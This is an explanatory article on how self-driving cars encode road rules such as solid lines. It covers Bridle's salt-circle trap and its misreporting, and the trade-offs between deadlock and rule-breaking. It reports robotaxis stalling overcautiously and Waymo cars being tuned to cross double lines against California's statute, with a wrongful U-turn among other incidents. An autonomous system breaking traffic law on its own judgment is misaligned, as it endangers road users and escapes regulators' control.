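# Rigid Driving Rules in Self-Driving Cars: How They Fail, How They Are Exploited, and What Is Proposed Instead

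## How a self-driving car turns road rules into decisions

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates, either with nobody at the wheel or with a person who only supervises. The best-known examples are robotaxis, driverless taxis run by companies such as Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Zoox, which Amazon owns. They have to obey the same traffic law as human drivers, but legislators wrote that law with people in mind. Someone who learns that drivers may not cross a solid line also understands, without being told, that a driver may need to cross it to get around a fallen tree. Software lacks that understanding unless a programmer builds it in or training produces it.

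A self-driving car's behavior therefore depends heavily on how its software encodes each rule. A car that can never cross a solid line will wait behind a broken-down van until the van moves, and in principle a solid line painted in a ring around the car could trap it permanently.

### From camera image to steering command

A car is driving down a two-lane street with a solid line between its lane and the oncoming one. Forty metres ahead, a broken-down van blocks part of the lane.

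Robotics engineers usually divide the work into sensing, planning and acting. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (Tong, Ajanovic and Stettinger, 2020) sorts the car's functions by whether they produce a model of the surroundings, a plan, or commands to the motors and steering. Perception, the sensing part, turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into objects, lanes and signs. Here its output would include a stationary van, the distance to it, and a solid line along the left edge of the lane. Planning uses only this output, so it can't account for a line that perception misses, and it treats a line that perception reports by mistake as real.

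Many cars also get the line from a detailed stored map. Tong and colleagues describe three layers in such maps: a road layer for navigation, a lane layer with centre lines or edges, and a localisation layer for working out where the car is. The map should also supply the traffic rules that apply at each spot. The planner can therefore still receive a line that is hidden under snow, but it can also receive one that a road crew removed last week. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as another input alongside the sensors, one that frees the onboard computer to focus on what is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

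Planning usually has three levels. The route planner picks the streets. The behaviour planner decides what to do next, such as keep driving, stop, change lane or go around. The local path planner works out the exact curve and the speed along it, and a controller converts the result into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a security study of planning software, calls this three-level design typical of industry-grade systems, and *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) still describes much the same pipeline as widely adopted. In the version in the survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), the behaviour planner chooses a point about five seconds ahead and a speed at which to reach it, and the local path planner looks for a comfortable trajectory that the car can physically follow.

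The route hasn't changed for the car behind the van, but its behaviour planner must choose between waiting and crossing the line to go around. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020) describes a known weakness of layered designs: the upper level often lacks detailed information, and the lower level cannot change the upper level's decision. The behaviour planner may therefore order a lane change for which the path planner can find no workable path.

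### Three ways to write "do not cross"

Engineers generally treat path planning as a search. The planner compares many candidate paths and picks the path x with the lowest J(x), a single number that adds up penalties for things like lost time, harsh braking and closeness to other road users. A builder can include the solid line in this search in two ways, or leave it out and rely on training.

The strictest option is a hard constraint, a condition that every permitted plan must satisfy whatever the cost. Let g(x) be the distance in metres by which the car's body reaches over the line at its worst moment, with a negative value if it stays short of the line. The planner then has to

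minimise J(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

The planner rejects a path that puts one tyre a centimetre over the line, however well it scores otherwise, but allows a plan to sit behind the van for an hour. Tong and colleagues describe a geometric version of the same idea, in which researchers represent a ban on changing lanes, or a red light, as an obstacle in the space that the planner searches, so the planner treats a painted line as it would a wall.

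Wan and colleagues reproduce a simplified piece of real code that works this way, from version 5.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The code checks whether the car can continue in its lane. It starts with the two lane edges as the limits of the available space, moves a limit inwards for each stationary obstacle, and subtracts a safety buffer of 0.4 metres. If the remaining gap is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide, the code marks the path as blocked. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the van takes up 1.2 metres of it. After the buffer is subtracted, 1.9 metres remain. That is 21 centimetres too narrow, so the code marks the path as blocked even if the road on the other side of the line is empty.

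The attraction for the builder is that anyone can inspect a hard constraint. An engineer can point to the place in the code, run it against thousands of scenes, and show a regulator that no permitted plan has g above zero. (This is a guarantee about the line as perception reports it, which is a weaker thing than a guarantee about the line on the road.)

A soft constraint puts a price on the violation instead. The planner now has to

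minimise J(x) + λ · max(0, g(x)),

where λ is the penalty per metre of overrun. Say that waiting behind the van costs 50 units, while going around costs 10 units plus the penalty for half a metre over the line. At λ = 60 the second plan comes to 40 and the car goes. At λ = 100 it comes to 60 and the car stays. The builder can trade the line off against delay, comfort or the risk from oncoming traffic, which is roughly what a sensible driver does.

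Somebody has to choose λ, and the same value has to serve for an empty street at noon and a blind bend at night, unless the other terms in J capture the difference. If the penalty for waiting grows with time, it will eventually exceed any finite penalty for crossing the line. A very large λ makes the soft constraint behave like a hard one. There is also a legal difficulty. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which led to a safety recall in the United States. They argue that people would probably regard such a system as unreasonably risky, even if a study showed that it reduced rear-end collisions, because it automates breaking traffic law. The same objection could be made to a penalty term for solid lines.

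The remaining option is to write no rule about the line and use a learned planner, whose behaviour comes from training on driving data. In Waymo's system, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the network predicts what the driver did in a recorded situation, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct prediction and weakens whatever led to a wrong one. If the drivers in the data nearly always keep to their side of a solid line but edge around a stranded van once the way is clear, the network will tend to do both.

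Tesla moved to this approach after years of hand-written modules because "codifying human values was really difficult", as its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk quoted by Understanding AI. One of his examples, deciding whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, is very similar to the van case. It appears in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, a 2025 report by the news site Teslarati. Learned habits can cover cases that nobody wrote down, which neither kind of written constraint can do. However, the builder can no longer point to the place in the code responsible for a decision. It is also hard to predict which new cases the habits will cover, and they will include the bad habits of the drivers in the data unless somebody filters them out.

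### Why standing still breaks so few rules

Two terms from computer science help describe what goes wrong behind the van. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In Lamport's example, one program puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one, which is true even if neither program does anything.

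A car that stays put in its lane likewise satisfies safety properties such as "do not hit anyone", "do not exceed the limit" and "do not cross the line", or at least is seldom at fault for breaking them. Reaching the destination is a liveness property, which is harder to test because a car that has waited ten minutes might still set off in the eleventh. Engineers can add a deadline, such as "pass the obstacle within two minutes", but then they have to decide what the car may do if it can only meet the deadline by crossing a solid line.

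Stricter safety rules tend to make this worse. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car surrounded by traffic cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. Forbidding every such situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot". The paper's own rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, instead require that a car never cause an accident, under reasonable assumptions about other drivers, and that its driving be useful as well as safe.

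The rule for following distance depends heavily on those assumptions. The rear car must leave at least the distance it would travel while reacting and braking, minus the distance the front car needs to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a front car that brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared needs at least 25 metres. If the front car is instead assumed to be able to brake infinitely hard, that distance falls to zero, and the rear car must treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. This is the safest setting, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that normal traffic could not flow under it.

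Other methods have the same problem. Some planners calculate every position that another vehicle could possibly reach and avoid all of them. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) shows that when a car using such a method tries to pass a slower vehicle in the next lane, the region to avoid keeps growing until it covers the whole road ahead, and the car can't make progress. In *Rules of the Road* (2020), Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues tried to prove both safety and progress for simulated cars that all follow one protocol. They could prove safety in all traffic conditions, but progress only in sparse traffic, even though every car was cooperating.

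This matters more because stopping is also the standard response to doubt. A planner with hard constraints needs a plan it can always fall back on, and braking is nearly always available. In the protocol of Cai and colleagues, the default backup plan is to brake as hard as possible until the car stands still. Commercial pressure probably favours stopping too. Wan and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that developers make behaviour planners as cautious as they can because a single fatal crash may bring lawsuits and suspend the business, whereas a needless stop usually delays the car by some minutes.

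Koopman and Widen note that a car may stop in a travel lane to reduce its own crash risk and so block an ambulance or fire engine. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases led to an injury, but they delayed and distracted crews.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a stopped car can usually request remote assistance from staff who answer its questions or suggest a path, and the software may reject their advice. Waymo reports having about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. All seven companies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 US Senate report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, use remote staff, generally for guidance only, although Tesla's staff can also drive the car themselves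 at up to 10 miles per hour.

### Roads as an open environment

An exception for broken-down vehicles would let the car cross the solid line to pass the van when the other side is clear, but it would not cover a mattress, a flooded dip or a herd of sheep. The car would also need a way to tell a broken-down vehicle from the last one in a queue.

Engineers call public roads an open environment, meaning that nobody can list in advance all the scenes a car may meet. Koopman and Widen add that dangerous oddities may have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a very large number of kinds, each very rare. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week. If there were ten thousand kinds of odd scene, and each turned up once in a hundred million miles, the fleet would meet any particular kind about twice a year but would meet some odd scene about 400 times a week. Fixing each kind after its first appearance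 would take years and would hardly reduce the weekly total at the start.

Testing can't cover every situation either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to lists of test scenarios because a car may pass every one and still fail in similar situations, much as a pupil can memorize the answers to last year's exam. Waymo, which simulates driving on a huge scale to look for rare events, says that finding every edge case is impossible.

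Any finite set of driving rules will eventually meet a case that its writers did not foresee. How serious this is depends on the car's response, and a car with hard constraints and a default stop stands still. Learned planners have the same problem because their training data is also finite. Koopman and Widen give the example of a system trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing, which fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or even to detect a person at all. When a written rule doesn't fit a case, it tends to fail in a way that an engineer can trace afterwards. Learned behaviour may handle the new case very well, or it may fail without warning.

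### Designs on the road in 2026

In 2022, programmed logic was the norm for behaviour planning in industry, and Wan and colleagues described learned planners as experimental. During 2024, Tesla replaced its hand-written commands with a single network, first for city streets and then, at the end of September, for highways, as Fortune (2025) reported. In Waymo's cars, a learned model now proposes the path and a separate onboard layer verifies it before the car follows it, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). By August 2026, Waymo was describing that layer as a check against hard physical limits and traffic laws.

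Zoox (2026) keeps the more traditional division into localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. It adds an independent collision check that has its own perception and can intervene if the planned path looks unsafe. Zoox does not say how much of its planner is learned.

In a design like Waymo's, the rule against crossing a solid line can affect a decision twice. The planner may tend to avoid crossing the line, and a written test may then check whatever the planner proposes against the rule. Waymo has not said whether its test would ever let a car cross a solid line to get around a van.

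## The salt circle: what James Bridle's trap shows and does not show

The best-known version of the painted trap is an artwork by the British artist James Bridle. In March 2017, Bridle poured two rings of salt onto a parking area on Mount Parnassus in central Greece, a solid ring a few metres across and a dashed ring around it. In the video, a small hatchback drives in, rolls back and forth a little, and stays there. *Autonomous Trap 001* (Bridle, 2017) describes the event as a performance and gives the date as 14 March.

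Where a solid and a dashed line run side by side on a road, a driver may cross from the dashed side to overtake, but not from the solid side. Bridle arranged the pair in a ring with the dashes on the outside, so the rule lets a car cross inwards from any direction but forbids it to cross back out. (Bridle calls this a European "No Entry" marking turned inwards, which has the same effect.) In *Failing to distinguish between a tractor trailer and the bright white sky*, Bridle (2017) writes that a car programmed to obey the rules of the road may enter but cannot leave.

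The hatchback had no such programming. In Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from the same month, Bridle said, "I don't actually have a self-driving car, unfortunately." The car in the picture was a research vehicle for building one, and Bridle thought the principles were sound. In We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding*, the interviewer wondered whether Bridle was hiding inside the car and driving it. Bridle replied that the car was not autonomous, so a person must have driven it in and kept it there.

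Bridle was working on a modest self-driving system. According to Macmillan's *Thinking Otherwise*, a chapter from Bridle's 2022 book, Bridle rented a SEAT, fitted it with inexpensive webcams, fixed a phone to the steering wheel and used code found online. A neural network learned to reproduce Bridle's speed and steering from the camera view. After a couple of weeks it could keep a vehicle on the road in a simulator, but it never quite drove the real car.

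Bridle told Vice that the trap was a form of political resistance, and that cab drivers of the future might chalk white lines on side streets to stop the self-driving Ubers that were putting them out of work. Bridle also told Madsen (2017), in *James Bridle*, that simply keeping open the possibility of stopping such machines is a radical act when people treat their arrival as inevitable.

Bridle also compared the trap to an adversarial example, an input designed to make a learning system go wrong. The comparison fits only partly. Adversarial images usually work because the software mistakes one thing for another, whereas the perception system of a car held by the ring would correctly report a closed solid line, and the problem would start in its behaviour planner. Bridle told Vice that the markings "confuse the car's vision system", but the later account, in which the car detects the marking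 and obeys it, is more interesting.

### How the picture became a fact

Some early news reports described Bridle's video accurately. Hunter-Hart's *This Artist Explains How to “Trap” a Self-Driving Car With Witchcraft* pointed out that the car only seemed to be autonomous, and Jalopnik's *Artist Imagines How We Might Trap Autonomous Cars In The Future* called the 90-second clip a bit of performance art.

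The art world was less careful. Nome, the Berlin gallery that exhibited the work, begins its caption in *Untitled (Autonomous Trap 001)* with "A self-driving car is trapped by a salt circle". Science Gallery London's *Autonomous Trap 001* describes a car that "cannot leave without breaking its own programming". *Cover's comment*, a note in an academic journal that put the work on its cover, repeats that the circle confuses the car's vision system and traps it. Captions often describe a work's fiction as though it were happening, and gallery visitors understand this convention, but outside the gallery the same sentences read like the report of an experiment.

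By July 2019 the video had gone viral for a second time. *This One Image Destroys Tesla’s Self-Driving Car Fantasy* (2019), an opinion piece, treated the video as showing a real failure and used it to criticize Tesla, although no Tesla appears in it.

The photograph later spread more widely, and the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction reconstructed how. In December 2021 somebody posted it on Twitter as a "fun fact", claiming that if the salt was laid out correctly, the software would read the ring as "no entry" and the car would "just sit there like an idiot". A Reddit post from the same month, since deleted, made much the same claim. In July 2022 the Facebook page of DIYauto.com posted a screenshot of the tweet with no visible date, which was shared nearly 100,000 times. Truth or Fiction traced the picture to Bridle's website and the Vice interview, which had settled the matter five years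 earlier.

The claim that Bridle trapped a self-driving car has spread more widely than its correction. Verso Books' *New Dark Age* (2023), a letter from an editor at Bridle's publisher, described how Bridle parked on the mountain, sprinkled salt around the car, set it to drive and recorded its attempts to escape, but the car had no means of driving itself. In March 2023 a Twitter user added a correction to another post repeating the story. The text, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), calls the story a myth that grew out of performance art. Saha's *Can A Circle Of Salt Paralyze A Self-Driving Car?* (2024) still presented it as something Bridle had demonstrated. A still photograph can't show whether anyone is driving, and the explanation that circulates with this one is short, funny and nearly right.

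Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the story some support when he replied on Twitter to a post about a Tesla caught in a circle of salt. According to Screen Rant's paraphrase, he said the lines would probably trap a car on Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, but a car running the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) would need a ring of cones. Both systems are meant to be used with a person behind the wheel who can take over and drive out, so his reply can only be about what the software would do on its own.

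Musk was making a prediction and reported no test. The prediction is reasonable because a car can't leave a ring of cones without hitting one, and builders have far less reason to relax a rule against collisions than a rule about painted lines. People have also stopped robotaxis with cones.

### What each kind of planner would do

If a driverless car were actually inside the ring and its perception system detected a closed solid line around it, what the car did next would depend on how its builder had written the rule.

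A hard constraint permits only plans with g(x) ≤ 0, which here are the paths that stay inside the ring. The planner picks the one with the lowest cost J(x). If J rewards getting closer to the destination, the car may first roll up to the salt on that side. Any further movement would add steering and braking costs without bringing the car closer, so the best available plan is to wait. Replanning gives the same result for as long as the salt remains. The car therefore satisfies the safety property, "never cross the line", but not the liveness property, "reach the destination".

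Nothing has malfunctioned in this story. The search found the true minimum, and an engineer who went through the logs would find every plan within its limits. Inside the ring, the builder's proof that no permitted plan crosses a solid line is also a proof that the car can't get out. (If a bumper already overhangs the salt, even standing still breaks the constraint and no permitted plan exists. The software then falls back on its default, which is usually to brake, so the car stays put in that case too.)

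Getting a car into the circle is less simple than the video makes it look. A car with a crude planner that treats every solid line as a wall, whichever side the dashes are on, would not enter, because the solid ring also blocks it from the outside. Someone would have to pour the salt around it while it was parked. Only a car with a more refined rule that accounts for direction would drive into the trap by itself.

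A soft constraint lets the car cross the line at a penalty, but the car will do so only if its planner looks far enough ahead. In an example with invented numbers, crossing carries a penalty of 600, waiting adds 10 a second, and the planner looks 8 seconds ahead, somewhat further than the five seconds or so in the survey *Self-Driving Cars*. Waiting for those 8 seconds adds up to only 80, so the car stays. At the next step the planner makes the same comparison, and the car stays again. After ten minutes the car has accumulated 6,000 in waiting penalties, ten times the penalty for crossing, but no single comparison included more than 80 of it.

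The builder could make the planner look further ahead. Waiting adds a penalty of 10 per second, so it exceeds the penalty for crossing once the planner counts more than 60 seconds, and the car then leaves at once. But predicting traffic a minute ahead is close to guesswork. Alternatively, the builder could cut the penalty for crossing to, say, 75. That also frees the car immediately, but it would then cross a solid line on an ordinary road whenever that saved eight seconds and no other term in J penalized the crossing.

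A better repair is to make the penalty for waiting grow with the time already waited. If the rate starts at 10 a second and rises by 1 for every second the car has stood there, and the planner applies the current rate to the whole of the next 8 seconds, then after 65 seconds the rate is 75 and waiting eight more seconds would add 600. Just after that, the car drives out of the ring. But it would also run a red light that lasts ninety seconds if the penalty for doing so were also 600. Each rule therefore needs its own penalty, and somebody has to decide which rules the car may never break, however long it has waited. Some researchers would rank the rules, so that a car may break a minor one when every alternative breaks something worse.

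The timer also has to count time without progress towards the destination. In Bridle's video the car shuffles back and forth. If the software counts only the seconds since the car last moved, each shuffle resets the count to zero and the penalty never builds up. Progress is harder to define than movement, because a car may need to drive away from its destination to get around a closed street.

All of this assumes that the planner takes the salt into account. A car that prioritizes its stored map over fresh paint might drive out, since no map would contain Bridle's ring. But stored maps go out of date, so builders have good reason to let new markings override them, in which case the salt could still trap the car. A cautious builder might have the software treat any mismatch between map and camera as uncertainty. That could turn out worse than either approach, because a car that stops when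 uncertain would stay in the ring even if its planner never classifies the salt as a line.

A learned planner with no line rule is the hardest to predict. Its training data will include hardly any drivers inside a ring of salt, so its behaviour depends on which familiar scene the ring most resembles. If the ring resembles a lane edge, the car might follow it in circles. If the data include many drivers crossing stray markings in car parks, the car will more likely leave.

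Bridle's own network was of this kind. The prints in *Activations* (Bridle, 2017) show its successive layers responding to the road ahead, and Bridle told We Make Money Not Art that the edges of the road and the white lines stood out as most significant. That means the lines helped the network steer, not that they would stop it from crossing them. Bridle conceded that it was "an open question" whether the training data of newer cars include rules like "no entry". The trap therefore fits Bridle's own machine rather badly, because it is meant for a car that follows written rules, and Bridle's network imitated Bridle's driving.

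There is some evidence that learned planners don't treat lines as impassable. Fortune reported in December 2025 on a US government investigation into Tesla's FSD, which cited 18 complaints from users whose cars had allegedly run red lights or swerved into other lanes, including into oncoming traffic. These are allegations about cars in moving traffic, but a system that crosses lines when it shouldn't is unlikely to be trapped by a ring of salt. The complaints also point to a risk of leaving the line rule out, since a car without it may be more likely to swerve into other lanes.

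### What has to hold for the trap to work

For the ring to hold a car indefinitely, all of the following must be true at once.

1. The car gets inside, either because its software applies the dashed-and-solid rule by direction or because someone pours the salt around it while it is parked.
2. Perception reports the salt as a road marking, identifies the solid line as the inner one, and finds no gap wide enough for the car.
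3. The planner gives the new marking priority over the stored map, or stops because the two disagree.
4. The rule against crossing is a hard constraint, or a soft one whose price exceeds any waiting cost that the planner ever adds up, or a learned habit strong enough to do the same job.
5. No exception elsewhere in the software, for instance for blocked roads, overrides the rule.
6. Nobody intervenes, whether a driver, a remote assistant or a passer-by with a broom.

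The person with the salt can influence the first two by laying it neatly and bringing plenty. Bridle ran out and had to drive to the nearest village for a few more kilos. The next three depend on the manufacturer, which could undo any of them with a software update once the trick became a nuisance.

The sixth condition usually fails for a commercial robotaxi, but that can take a while. The Daily Dot's *Waymo autonomous taxi gets trapped in a parking lot* (2024) reported that a driverless Waymo entered a post office car park in Venice, California, and tried to leave through a gate that was locked. It circled the car park five times before an employee sent by Waymo took the wheel. Ettinger's *Waymo driverless car gets trapped in parking lot until human overrides it* puts the wait for help at eight minutes. Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times* describes another Waymo,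 with nobody inside, that drove around a roundabout 37 times.

Neither case tests the effect of paint, because a locked gate is a real barrier and the roundabout had open exits. They do show that a commercial car can make no progress for minutes, even while moving, without breaking any obvious safety rule. With remote staff and recovery drivers on call, "trapped" is a strong word for what a working salt ring would do to a robotaxi, since it would probably delay the car by some minutes and require a call-out.

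Web searches found no test of the salt circle, controlled or informal, on a Tesla or a Waymo. A company may have run one privately, and the searches could have missed an academic test. The absence is a little surprising, because the experiment needs only an empty car park and some salt, and Musk made a prediction that any Tesla owner could check.

The nearest comparison is a test in which the YouTuber Mark Rober filmed a Tesla on Autopilot driving through a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead. Tangermann reported in *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall* that another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD switched on, and a Model Y with an older computer also drove through the wall. According to InsideEVs, a Cybertruck with newer hardware and version 13 of the software stopped fully on each of several runs.

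This test checks whether a car's perception notices an obstacle, so it reveals little about whether a planner obeys a line. But two cars from one manufacturer, both running a product called Full Self-Driving, gave opposite results. A video of a Tesla staying in a salt circle, or driving out of one, would therefore show how that model and software version behaves, but probably little about others.

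### Is the criticism unfair?

Within months of the video, Stefano Longo, who taught vehicle control at Cranfield University in England, called it "an unfair criticism" in *The Autonomous Vehicle Battle Between AI and its Application* (Longo, 2017). He argued that the car was not an autonomous vehicle and that the technology to recognise such a trap already existed.

The first ground is correct. The video doesn't show how any self-driving car behaves, and anyone who cites it as a failure of Tesla or Waymo has the facts wrong.

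The second is weaker. Longo names no system that could recognise the trap. Even with such a system, a car whose rule against crossing is a hard constraint would have no permitted way out unless a builder had also written an exception for markings that the software classifies as fake. That exception is dangerous because the software will occasionally misclassify a real line and drive across it. The system would also have to recognise more than rings. Two solid lines across the ends of an alley would also trap the car, and so might many arrangements that nobody has thought of yet.

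Longo partly concedes this. In the same article, Longo calls the stunt a signal of a coming contest between car designers and a "sometimes ugly real world", and admits that nobody yet knows what all the "salt circle" traps might be.

A conditional claim still holds despite the objection. If a car is forbidden ever to cross a line, relies on the markings it detects on the ground, and stops when no permitted path remains, then a few kilos of salt can trap it until someone comes to help. The trap requires no sensor flaw or hacking skill. The argument would be just as sound if Bridle had drawn a diagram instead of making a video.

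Whether any commercial car meets the condition is a separate question, and there is a slight indication that Waymo's cars do not. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's Ludwick says that the rules of the road can conflict and that the cars' decisions involve trade-offs. Ludwick's example is that a driver is not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but is also not supposed to sit behind a stopped delivery truck and hold up traffic.

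## The double-parked truck and the double solid line

A delivery driver can unintentionally cause the same deadlock as Bridle's salt. The driver stops the truck in the only lane on its side of a street with a double solid line down the middle, then carries a sofa into a building. The Gazetteer SF opinion piece *Waymos double parking problem is our double parking problem* describes San Francisco as full of drivers who block a lane while they wait for food or pick someone up, and complains that Waymo's cars now do it too. One passenger told The Wall Street Journal that their Waymo sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

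The truck is a milder trap than the ring because it eventually drives off, but it is far more common. It also doesn't depend on the car misreading anything. A car that correctly detects the truck and the line, but treats the line as a hard constraint, waits until the delivery is finished.

### What the law allows

Whether the waiting car is obeying the law or being needlessly timid depends on where it is.

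California has the strictest text of the three compared here. *Vehicle Code section 21460*, as reproduced by Public.Law, prohibits driving to the left of double solid yellow lines except to turn left at an intersection or into or out of a driveway or private road, to make a lawful U-turn, or where signs have reassigned the lanes. A driver with a broken line on the near side may cross to overtake. The section has no exception for passing a stopped vehicle. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* adds that drivers may use the other side when construction or other signs tell them to because their own side is closed or blocked. A truck's hazard lights are not such a sign, so on the plain text a driver who crosses the double line to get around the truck breaks the rule.

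Chris Ludwick, the Waymo product manager whose example closed the last section, describes this as a conflict between two rules, one against crossing the line and one against obstructing traffic. This slightly overstates the legal case for crossing. The duty not to obstruct applies most naturally to the truck driver, who chose to stop there, and waiting is excusable for a car that may not lawfully pass. The conflict is between the line rule and the practical need to keep traffic moving.

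Britain's traffic sign regulations, in *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, require drivers to keep to their own side of a continuous line, but allow them to cross or straddle it, "if it is safe to do so and if necessary", to pass a stationary vehicle, to avoid an accident, or because of circumstances outside their control. On the same conditions, they may cross or straddle the line to pass a cyclist, a horse or a working road maintenance vehicle that is moving at no more than 10 mph. A uniformed police officer can also direct a driver across. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, allows a driver to cross to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary, "provided the road is clear".

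The British regulations also forbid stopping beside such a line, but they let a vehicle stop there to load or unload goods if it can't do so elsewhere. So the truck may legally stop and the car may legally pass it.

Spain is a civil-law country, where written codes and not court decisions are the main source of law. As issued in 2003, article 88 of its general traffic regulations let a driver pass an immobilised vehicle on a stretch where overtaking was forbidden, even if that meant using part of the left-hand lane, once the driver had made sure that it was safe. The article left out vehicles that had stopped because of the traffic. (Spain has amended the regulations since, including in June 2026.)

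A self-driving car can pass the truck while following the British text exactly, but not while following the Californian text exactly. The deadlock in California therefore comes from the wording of the law, not from a programming mistake, and a company that wants its cars to get past the truck has to decide that they will sometimes break the letter of the law.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, such as "Do not cross the double line", which settles in advance what is forbidden, and a standard, such as "Drive with due care", which describes the quality of conduct required and leaves someone to judge later whether a driver met it. Anyone with a photograph can check whether a driver crossed the line, but the rule also forbids some harmless crossings. A standard can fit every case, but nobody knows for certain what it requires in a particular case until someone has judged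 it.

The best-known standard for self-driving cars is in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Section 2 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The statement takes effect only after both Houses of Parliament approve it, and in June 2026 the government was still consulting on a draft.

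A careful and competent driver would presumably go around the truck when the way was clear, but that phrase has no clear definition. The consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that an earlier call for evidence did not produce one, and that people in public workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British government considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce enough data to test it.

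The draft lists ten principles instead. The first is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including road markings, and the third asks for "timely and contextually appropriate action" to deal with hazards. These two don't conflict in the case of the truck, because the Highway Code already contains an exception for it. In California, a similar pair would conflict, and the builder would have to choose between them.

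An engineer can turn the rule into the constraint g(x) ≤ 0 from the first section, but no such formula exists for "careful and competent". The planner's developers have to translate that standard into penalties, thresholds and training examples, which amount to a set of rules the public can't read. Following the written rules to the letter also causes problems. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* describes a prototype that the parts maker Delphi sent from San Francisco to New York. The car kept to every speed limit, even where that held up traffic, and other drivers responded with rude gestures.

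The British exception has the form of a rule, with a closed list of permitted reasons, but two of its conditions, "safe" and "necessary", are standards. Coding "the line is a hard constraint unless the exception applies" is easier than determining when the exception applies. The car has to establish that the vehicle ahead is stationary, that it needs to pass, and that passing is safe. Once the exception is in place, an error in any of these judgments can send the car into the oncoming lane.

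### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

In December 2025, Waymo's Ludwick told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary for operating at scale in a city as busy as San Francisco. Ludwick said that cars that are too passive become disruptive themselves. A human stuck behind a delivery truck would cross the double line to get around it, and according to the newspaper's paraphrase, Waymo's cars now do the same. If so, the onboard layer that checks each proposed path against traffic law must make some allowance for this case, but Waymo has not published what it is.

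The passenger who had once waited behind the furniture delivery said the cars now go around obstacles as well as an Uber driver would, though sometimes so closely that it alarms her.

Other people noticed less welcome changes. One driver saw two Waymos change lanes at the same moment in a two-lane tunnel where the driver had never seen anyone do so. In San Bruno, south of San Francisco, two police officers saw a Waymo make a U-turn under a sign that prohibited it and pulled the car over. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's loudspeaker. At the time, Californian police could not ticket a car without a driver, though the law was about to change. A pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front bumper, and there was a second-hand report of one rolling through a stop. Waymo replied that its cars are designed to stop fully, and Ludwick would not discuss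 individual incidents.

These anecdotes don't show that the change made for delivery trucks also caused the U-turn. A missed sign would explain it equally well. But some spillover would not be surprising, since a lower penalty for crossing the line, as with the salt ring, also applies on streets where nothing blocks the way. An explicit exception for passing stationary vehicles would be easier to contain because it leaves the rule unchanged everywhere else.

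Katherine Bindley, who wrote the Journal's article, told Rascoe on American public radio that Waymo was clear it had not set out to make the cars bend rules (*Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*). That is hard to reconcile with Ludwick's own example, because going around the truck bends the rule in section 21460, and the company has taught its cars to do it. Koopman and Widen objected that software that rolled through stop signs automates breaking the law. The same objection applies here, although this violation has a much better excuse.

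A 2024 case that predates the Journal's report shows what can go wrong after a car crosses the line. The forum thread *Waymo illegal overtake into wrong-way driving*, started by stefan_, discusses a video of a Waymo in San Francisco that crossed a double line to overtake a crowd of people on motorised unicycles. The car stayed in the oncoming lane, for about two blocks by one commenter's estimate, until riders steered in front of it and forced it to stop. Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle, in a statement quoted by another commenter, that the car had detected a risk that someone in the crowd had fallen. Waymo said the car began to pass when the opposing lane was clear, then stayed there "for longer than necessary" to avoid getting too close to the riders or cutting them off.

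On that account, the car was cautious at each step. It avoided a person who might be lying in the road, waited for a clear lane, and did not squeeze back in among unprotected riders. But it ended up driving on the wrong side of the street, because it had started a pass that made sense only if the obstacle stayed still. The group kept moving along with the car, so the pass never ended. Several commenters suggested that the car should have slowed down and pulled in behind the group. A planner that can cross a line therefore also needs a way to abandon the crossing.

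### The queue on Brannan Street

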